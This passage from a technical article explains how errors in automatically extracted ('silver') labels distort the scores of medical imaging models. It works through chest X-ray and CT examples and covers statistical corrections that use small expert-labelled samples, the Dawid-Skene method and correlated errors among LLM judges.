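An expert who agrees with the majority 90% of the time has an expected F1 of 0.90 if half the images are positive, 0.64 if 10% are, and 0.15 if 1% are. These figures assume that the expert disagrees with the majority at the same rate on positive and negative images. Experts probably make fewer false alarms than that on obviously normal X-rays, so 0.15 may be too low.

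A low human score makes it easier for a model to appear equal to an expert. Elangovan and colleagues point to earlier claims of expert-level performance on CheXpert, which rested on average F1 scores of 0.60 for the model and 0.62 for the radiologists. Scores this close are weak evidence of similar skill, because they can hide a gap like Gemini 3's on support devices. GPT-5.1's gap there was similar, at more than 22 points on images with a unanimous vote.

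### Which rankings are safe

For yes-or-no questions, a large enough lead shows that the leading model is more accurate, whatever the pattern of errors in the reference. The lead is most inflated when the leading model repeats every reference error and its rival repeats none, which adds twice the reference's error rate to the gap. If 6% of the reference labels are wrong, a lead of more than 12 points is therefore safe. A smaller lead is safe only if the models repeat the reference's errors at similar rates.

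Errors in the reference also make a single score uncertain. A model that scores 92% against a reference with 6% of its labels wrong could have a true accuracy anywhere from 86% to 98%.

Bae and colleagues scored the same five models on their validation and test questions, which is the closest published comparison of silver and gold scores. An asterisk marks models they had pre-trained on MIMIC-CXR images and reports.

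| Model | Silver validation questions (%) | Gold test questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| M3AE* | 70.2 | 69.2 |
| M3AE | 68.9 | 68.9 |
| MedViLL* | 64.7 | 63.6 |
| PubMedCLIP* | 56.6 | 56.5 |
| PubMedCLIP | 55.1 | 54.9 |

The models rank in the same order on the silver and gold sets, and no score changes by more than 1.1 points. This suggests that silver answers are good enough to separate M3AE from PubMedCLIP. They are less convincing for separating the two versions of M3AE, because a lead of 1.3 points on the silver questions shrinks to 0.3 on the gold ones, within the reported margin of ±0.4. Some of the changes may also come from the different images in the two sets.

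All five models were trained on the same silver labels, which probably gave them similar tendencies and helped preserve their ranking. Small differences in score are unreliable even among models with similar training, as the changed rankings of Fytas and colleagues' fine-tuned models show.

The riskiest comparison is between a model trained on a labeler's output and one that was not. Lotfinia and colleagues used a second test set of 1,380 questions from CheXpert, with answers from the automatic labeler. On such a set, a classifier trained on CheXpert labels could beat a general-purpose vision-language model partly because it had learned when the labeler tends to produce a "yes".

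Chest ImaGenome can be used to test for this directly. Its 500 gold patients have both silver and gold labels, so an evaluator can score the same answers against each set and see whether the models' ranking changes. Wu and colleagues also list these patients' images so that developers can exclude them from training. A model trained on their silver labels could have memorised the pipeline's mistakes.

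## Correcting scores with a small expert-labelled sample

Even when expert labels for every question are out of reach, a benchmark builder can often get a few hundred. One radiologist could label 500 reports in under six hours at the 40 seconds per report that Fink and colleagues measured. An evaluator can use this sample to estimate how much a silver score differs from the score that expert labels would give.

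Much recent statistical work on this problem is about "LLM judges", language models that grade other models' answers. The same mathematics applies to silver labels, because in both cases every item has a label from a cheap but fallible source and a small sample also has expert labels.

### Inverting the error formula

Suppose an evaluator knows q, the share of stored answers that are correct, and the model's errors are independent of the reference's. Solving the earlier formula for the model's real accuracy, p, gives:

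p = (observed score − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1)

At q = 0.94, an observed score of 85.2% becomes (0.852 − 0.06) / 0.88 = 90%. The division also magnifies random error by 14% at q = 0.94 and by 67% at q = 0.80.

Rogan and Gladen published a more general version in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

Prevalence = (share labeled positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

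In the earlier pneumonia example, the reference marked 1,450 of 10,000 patients as positive, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. The formula gives (0.145 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.95 = 10%, the true prevalence. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to a model's accuracy. Sensitivity is then the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects.

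Both formulas require the error rates to be the same in the expert-labelled cases and the cases being scored. The simple inversion also requires the model's errors to be independent of the reference's, and it fails badly when they aren't. Model B in the previous section repeated half of the reference's errors, and its score of 92.0% happened to equal its real accuracy. Inversion would raise that score to 97.7% and widen Model B's lead over Model A, which is the better model.

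The Rogan-Gladen formula corrects Model B's score accurately only with error rates measured on Model B's own answers. Scoring against the silver labels marks 96.7% of Model B's right answers as right, but only 62.5% of its wrong answers as wrong. For Model A, both rates are 94%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such differences in real data. It measures judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge exam for language models, Mistral Large's value as a judge was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. A correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked the worse one higher with high confidence.

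### The difference estimator

A safer method skips the error rates and measures the difference directly:

Corrected score = mean silver score on all questions + mean (expert score − silver score) on the expert sample

An answer's silver score is 1 if it matches the silver label and 0 otherwise, and its expert score is defined the same way using the expert's label. The expected correction raises Model A's score by 5.3 points, from 88.7% to 94.0%, and leaves Model B's unchanged. The corrected scores rank the two models correctly even though one of them shares the silver labels' errors.

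Survey statisticians have long used this estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to many other quantities and gave it its current name. The method assumes nothing about how the labeler works. However, the expert sample must be drawn at random from the same population as the silver questions, and the labeler must not have learned from that sample.

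When an LLM judge scores answers, experts usually have to grade each new model's answers separately. In a benchmark with fixed questions, one expert label per question is enough to score every model.

The corrected score can be no more accurate than the expert labels. If the experts label from the reports, the correction removes extraction errors but does not recover findings the radiologists left out.

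#### A worked example

A hypothetical benchmark has 25,000 yes-or-no questions with silver labels, 6% of which are wrong, and another 500 questions with expert labels. The model being tested is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the errors in the silver labels.

With the expert labels alone, the standard error is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 500), or 1.34 points. For the difference estimator, the expert and silver scores differ only on the 6% of questions with a wrong silver label, and the average difference is 4.8 points. The variance of the differences is 0.06 − 0.048², or 0.0577. Dividing this by 500, adding a small term for the 25,000 silver questions and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.10 points, the same as about 750 expert labels alone would give.

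For a model that is right 95% of the time, the same method makes the estimate less precise. The standard error is 0.97 points with the expert labels alone and 1.09 with the difference estimator. This is because the expert scores vary only with the model's errors (5%), while the differences vary with the reference's errors (6%). As a rule of thumb, the plain version stops helping once the model makes fewer mistakes than the reference.

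A tuned version gives the silver labels a weight, λ:

Corrected score = expert mean + λ × (silver mean on the other questions − silver mean on the expert sample)

A λ of 0 ignores the silver labels, and a λ of 1 gives the plain difference estimator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. With the best λ, the estimate is never worse than one from the expert labels alone. In this example, the best λ is 0.62 for the 90% model and 0.44 for the 95% model.

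The table gives the standard error in points. The Rogan-Gladen column assumes that the evaluator estimates both error rates from the same 500 labels.

| Model's real accuracy | Expert labels alone | Rogan-Gladen | Plain difference | Tuned difference | Expert labels that would match the tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.05 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.07 | 1,840 |
| 90% | 1.34 | 1.23 | 1.10 | 0.91 | 1,090 |
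| 95% | 0.97 | 1.23 | 1.09 | 0.76 | 820 |

Chen and colleagues proved that the plain difference estimator has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator in large samples. Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan-Gladen because, unlike the difference estimator, it stays unbiased when the model is right more often on the expert sample than on the other questions, provided the judge's error rates are the same on both.

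Chest ImaGenome's gold findings come only from first reports, so a correction based on them could be wrong for follow-up reports.

#### Sample size

The 500 labels in the example come from unrelated questions, but errors in real labels cluster, because one misread sentence can produce a dozen of them. If the errors in ten labels from the same report have a correlation of 0.3, those labels provide as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 2.7, independent labels. At that rate, 500 labels from 50 reports are equivalent to about 135 independent labels. An evaluator should sample patients rather than labels, and resample whole patients when calculating a confidence interval.

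Comparing two models takes more expert labels than scoring one. For an 80% chance of detecting the real two-point gap between Models A and B, whose errors are otherwise unrelated, an evaluator needs about 2,550 expert labels with or without the plain correction, and about 1,800 with a tuned correction. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and an R package for planning such studies, given the number of silver labels available.

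### The limit on savings

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no unbiased method can have lower variance than the tuned estimator when scores are either right or wrong, experts label a random sample, and the method ignores the content of the questions. Even unlimited silver labels can increase the effective size of the expert sample by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between silver and expert scores.

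They also proved that this factor is at most two if the silver and expert scores agree on at least half of the questions but no more often than the model is right. With 6% silver error on yes-or-no questions, the scores agree 94% of the time. The limit then applies to the 95% model, whose best possible factor is 1.65, but not to the 90% model, whose factor can reach 2.24.

In their experiments, the savings were usually smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU, an older exam for language models, the factor exceeded two only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. High agreement does not guarantee any saving. If a model is right 95% of the time and the silver labels mark a random 95% of its answers as right, the silver and true scores agree on 90.5% of questions, but the silver labels provide no saving.

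There are some ways around the limit. Dorner and colleagues mention tasks where grading is much easier than answering, and non-uniform sampling plans. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) divide the questions into groups and sample expert labels within each. For chest X-rays, grouping by finding would make sense, since labelers are much worse at some findings than at others.

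The savings are least useful for report-based labels, where silver labels are most accurate. A factor of two saves a radiologist about six hours per 500 reports, and it may be simpler to label another 500. Labelling images takes much longer, about 25 hours per reader for 500 images, but silver labels also disagree with image readings far more often. If 20% of the silver labels were wrong, the factor for the 90% model would be at most 1.2.

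### Methods for when no label is trusted

If there are no expert labels, an evaluator can try to estimate each labeler's accuracy from how often the labelers agree. Suppose three labelers make independent errors on yes-or-no labels and are equally accurate on both kinds of case. Two labelers with accuracies q₁ and q₂ agree on a share a₁₂ of the labels, where:

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1)

Three labelers give three such equations with three unknowns. If every pair agrees on 82% of the labels, each labeler must be 90% accurate. (They could also all be 10% accurate, so the method has to assume that they beat guessing.)

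The Dawid-Skene method, from 1979, handles more categories and uneven error rates. It runs in a loop:

1. Guess the true label of each case, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each labeler confuses one category with another.
3. Recalculate the probability of each true label, giving more weight to the labelers that look reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

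Two labelers provide too little information to separate their error rates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which classifies code comments, therefore used 400 human labels to set the starting values of the Dawid-Skene method for two language models. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out that Dawid-Skene does not account for some cases being harder than others. An alternative, GLAD, does, but it assumes that errors are symmetric.

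Dawid-Skene is a latent-class model, which means it treats the true label as a hidden variable. Basic versions of these models cannot detect an error that all the labelers make. Suppose the three labelers are each 90% accurate, but all three mislabel the same 5% of cases and their other errors are independent. Every pair then agrees on 90.5% of the labels, and the model estimates each labeler's accuracy at 95% because it counts the shared errors as correct.

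The same problem arises with diagnostic tests. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated 500 people taking five tests, four of which worked in similar ways. Models that wrongly assumed the tests' errors were independent gave biased results. Treating the fifth test as a perfect reference also caused bias, underestimating the specificity of the other four by at least 10%. Keddie and colleagues recommend models that allow for shared errors even when researchers are unsure whether there are any.

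Such models still depend on assumptions about which tests are alike. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* advises analysts to specify these assumptions in advance, based on how the tests work. The CheXpert, NegBio, CheXbert and ChestPheNoT labelers are all related through shared phrases or training labels, so treating them as independent would be a serious error.

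Language models from different companies also make correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones under the formula used above for clustered labels. The majority vote was correct on 72.0% of questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. Across the study's datasets, Dawid-Skene and weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual and simulated panels, even with access to the correct answers.

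Those questions deliberately include many on which people disagree, so the correlation may be lower for plain statements in radiology reports, though it could be just as high for hedged ones.

### Reviewing disagreements

Experts can find more errors in the same amount of time by reviewing the labels most likely to be wrong. One sign of an error is that a language model assigns a different label from the stored one. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that the higher the language models' confidence in a different label, the more often expert relabeling showed that the original label was wrong.

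The results need weighting, because disagreements are not typical cases. In an invented example, a language model disagrees with 500 of 10,000 silver labels. An expert reviews 200 of the disagreements and finds 140 silver errors, then reviews 200 of the agreements and finds two. The raw error rate in the review is 142 out of 400, or 35.5%. The correct estimate weights each group by its share of the dataset:

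0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 1% = 4.45%

The standard error is about 0.7 points, compared with 1.0 for a simple random sample of 400. More than a fifth of the estimated errors are among the agreements, so an expert who skipped that group would miss them. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of design by sampling expert labels in proportion to the remaining uncertainty.

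Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, reviewed disagreements between GPT-5.4's labels and the existing ones in CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans with report-based labels for 18 abnormalities. GPT-5.4's labels matched 96.4% of 439,812 existing labels. Agreement was lowest for lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), at 79.4%, partly because some reports mention small nodes that are not enlarged.

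Radiologists then compared 200 of the disagreements with the reports. They agreed with GPT-5.4 in 91 of 100 lymphadenopathy cases and in 72 of 100 cases from the other categories. Yamagishi and colleagues warn that these figures do not measure the dataset's overall accuracy. Weighting the figures by category gives a rough minimum of 12,000 wrong labels, or 2.8%. The real number is higher if GPT-5.4 and the existing labels share some errors.

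A different shortcut is to review only the questions on which the model under test was marked wrong. This makes comparisons with other models unfair, because it corrects the reference errors that lowered the model's score but keeps those that raised it. After this review, Model B's score would rise from 92.0% to 95.0%, three points above its real accuracy, and Model A's would rise to 94.4%, so Model B would still come first. If experts instead reviewed every question on which either model disagreed with the reference, and both models were scored on all the corrections, Model A would score about 94.2% and Model B about 92.2%.

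### Replacing silver labels with a vote

Language models are now good enough that a benchmark builder can consider relabeling a whole dataset. Yamagishi and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2 on the CT-RATE reports and took the majority label. They compared these labels with those radiologists had assigned from the text of 100 randomly chosen reports.

| Labels | Average F1 (%) | Average kappa |
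|---|---|---|
| Original CT-RATE | 93.8 | 0.923 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.1 | 0.940 |
| Majority of three models | 96.0 | 0.951 |

The vote is probably an improvement, but 100 reports are too few to be sure about individual findings. A finding present in 10% of reports appears about ten times, so one report can change its recall by ten points. Two of the three models are from OpenAI, so they could make the same mistake and outvote the third.

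All three models were prompted to mark uncertain findings as present and unmentioned findings as absent. Voting cannot correct errors caused by these rules or recover findings the radiologists left out of their reports. A reference made by GPT-5.4 could also favour related models in a later benchmark. Relabelling therefore reduces the need for expert labels but does not remove it. A builder who relabels a dataset should keep the old labels available so that earlier scores remain comparable.

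### Testing on gold labels only

The simplest fix is to use the silver labels only for training and to test models on the expert-labelled sample alone. The scores then need no statistical correction, and they are almost as precise as corrected scores when the model is more accurate than the silver labels. However, a small sample leaves each score uncertain. A model that gets 180 of 200 questions right scores 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 85% to 93%.

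For rare findings the intervals are much wider. If a model detects nine of ten fractures, the usual formula gives an interval of 71% to 109% for sensitivity, which cannot exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples better, runs from 60% to 98%. Elangovan and colleagues calculate that someone tossing a coin has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight of ten yes-or-no cases right, but almost no chance of getting at least 80 of 100.

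A benchmark builder can deliberately select cases with rare findings, as REVEAL-CXR did, but must then weight the results to estimate accuracy on ordinary patients. If experts labeled the images, publishing each reader's vote also helps. Elangovan and colleagues recommend scoring cases with high and low agreement separately. They treat a senior reader's casting vote as one more opinion, which another senior reader might reverse.

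### What a benchmark paper should report

A reader needs some basic facts about the labels to judge a silver score, and the builder can supply most of them without extra work.

- The source of the labels, including the labeler's version, its prompt if it is a language model, and the report sections it processed.
- The error rate for each finding, with the number of positive cases behind it. The paper should also state how the expert sample was drawn, whether the experts read reports or images, and whether they saw the software's output first.
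- The treatment of findings that the report does not mention, and the share of "no" answers that rest on an explicit statement. If the share is low, a second score on explicit negatives alone would show how much depends on the blanks.
- The treatment of uncertain findings, preferably with scores for more than one rule.
- Any overlap between the labelers used for training and testing. Where there is overlap, the model's score needs a check against expert labels.

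A builder who has no expert labels can still report a range. In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) calculated such limits for a finding with 30% prevalence and labels with 90% sensitivity and specificity. A model with a true sensitivity of 80% could appear to have a sensitivity as low as 62%, depending only on which cases the labeler and the model get wrong.
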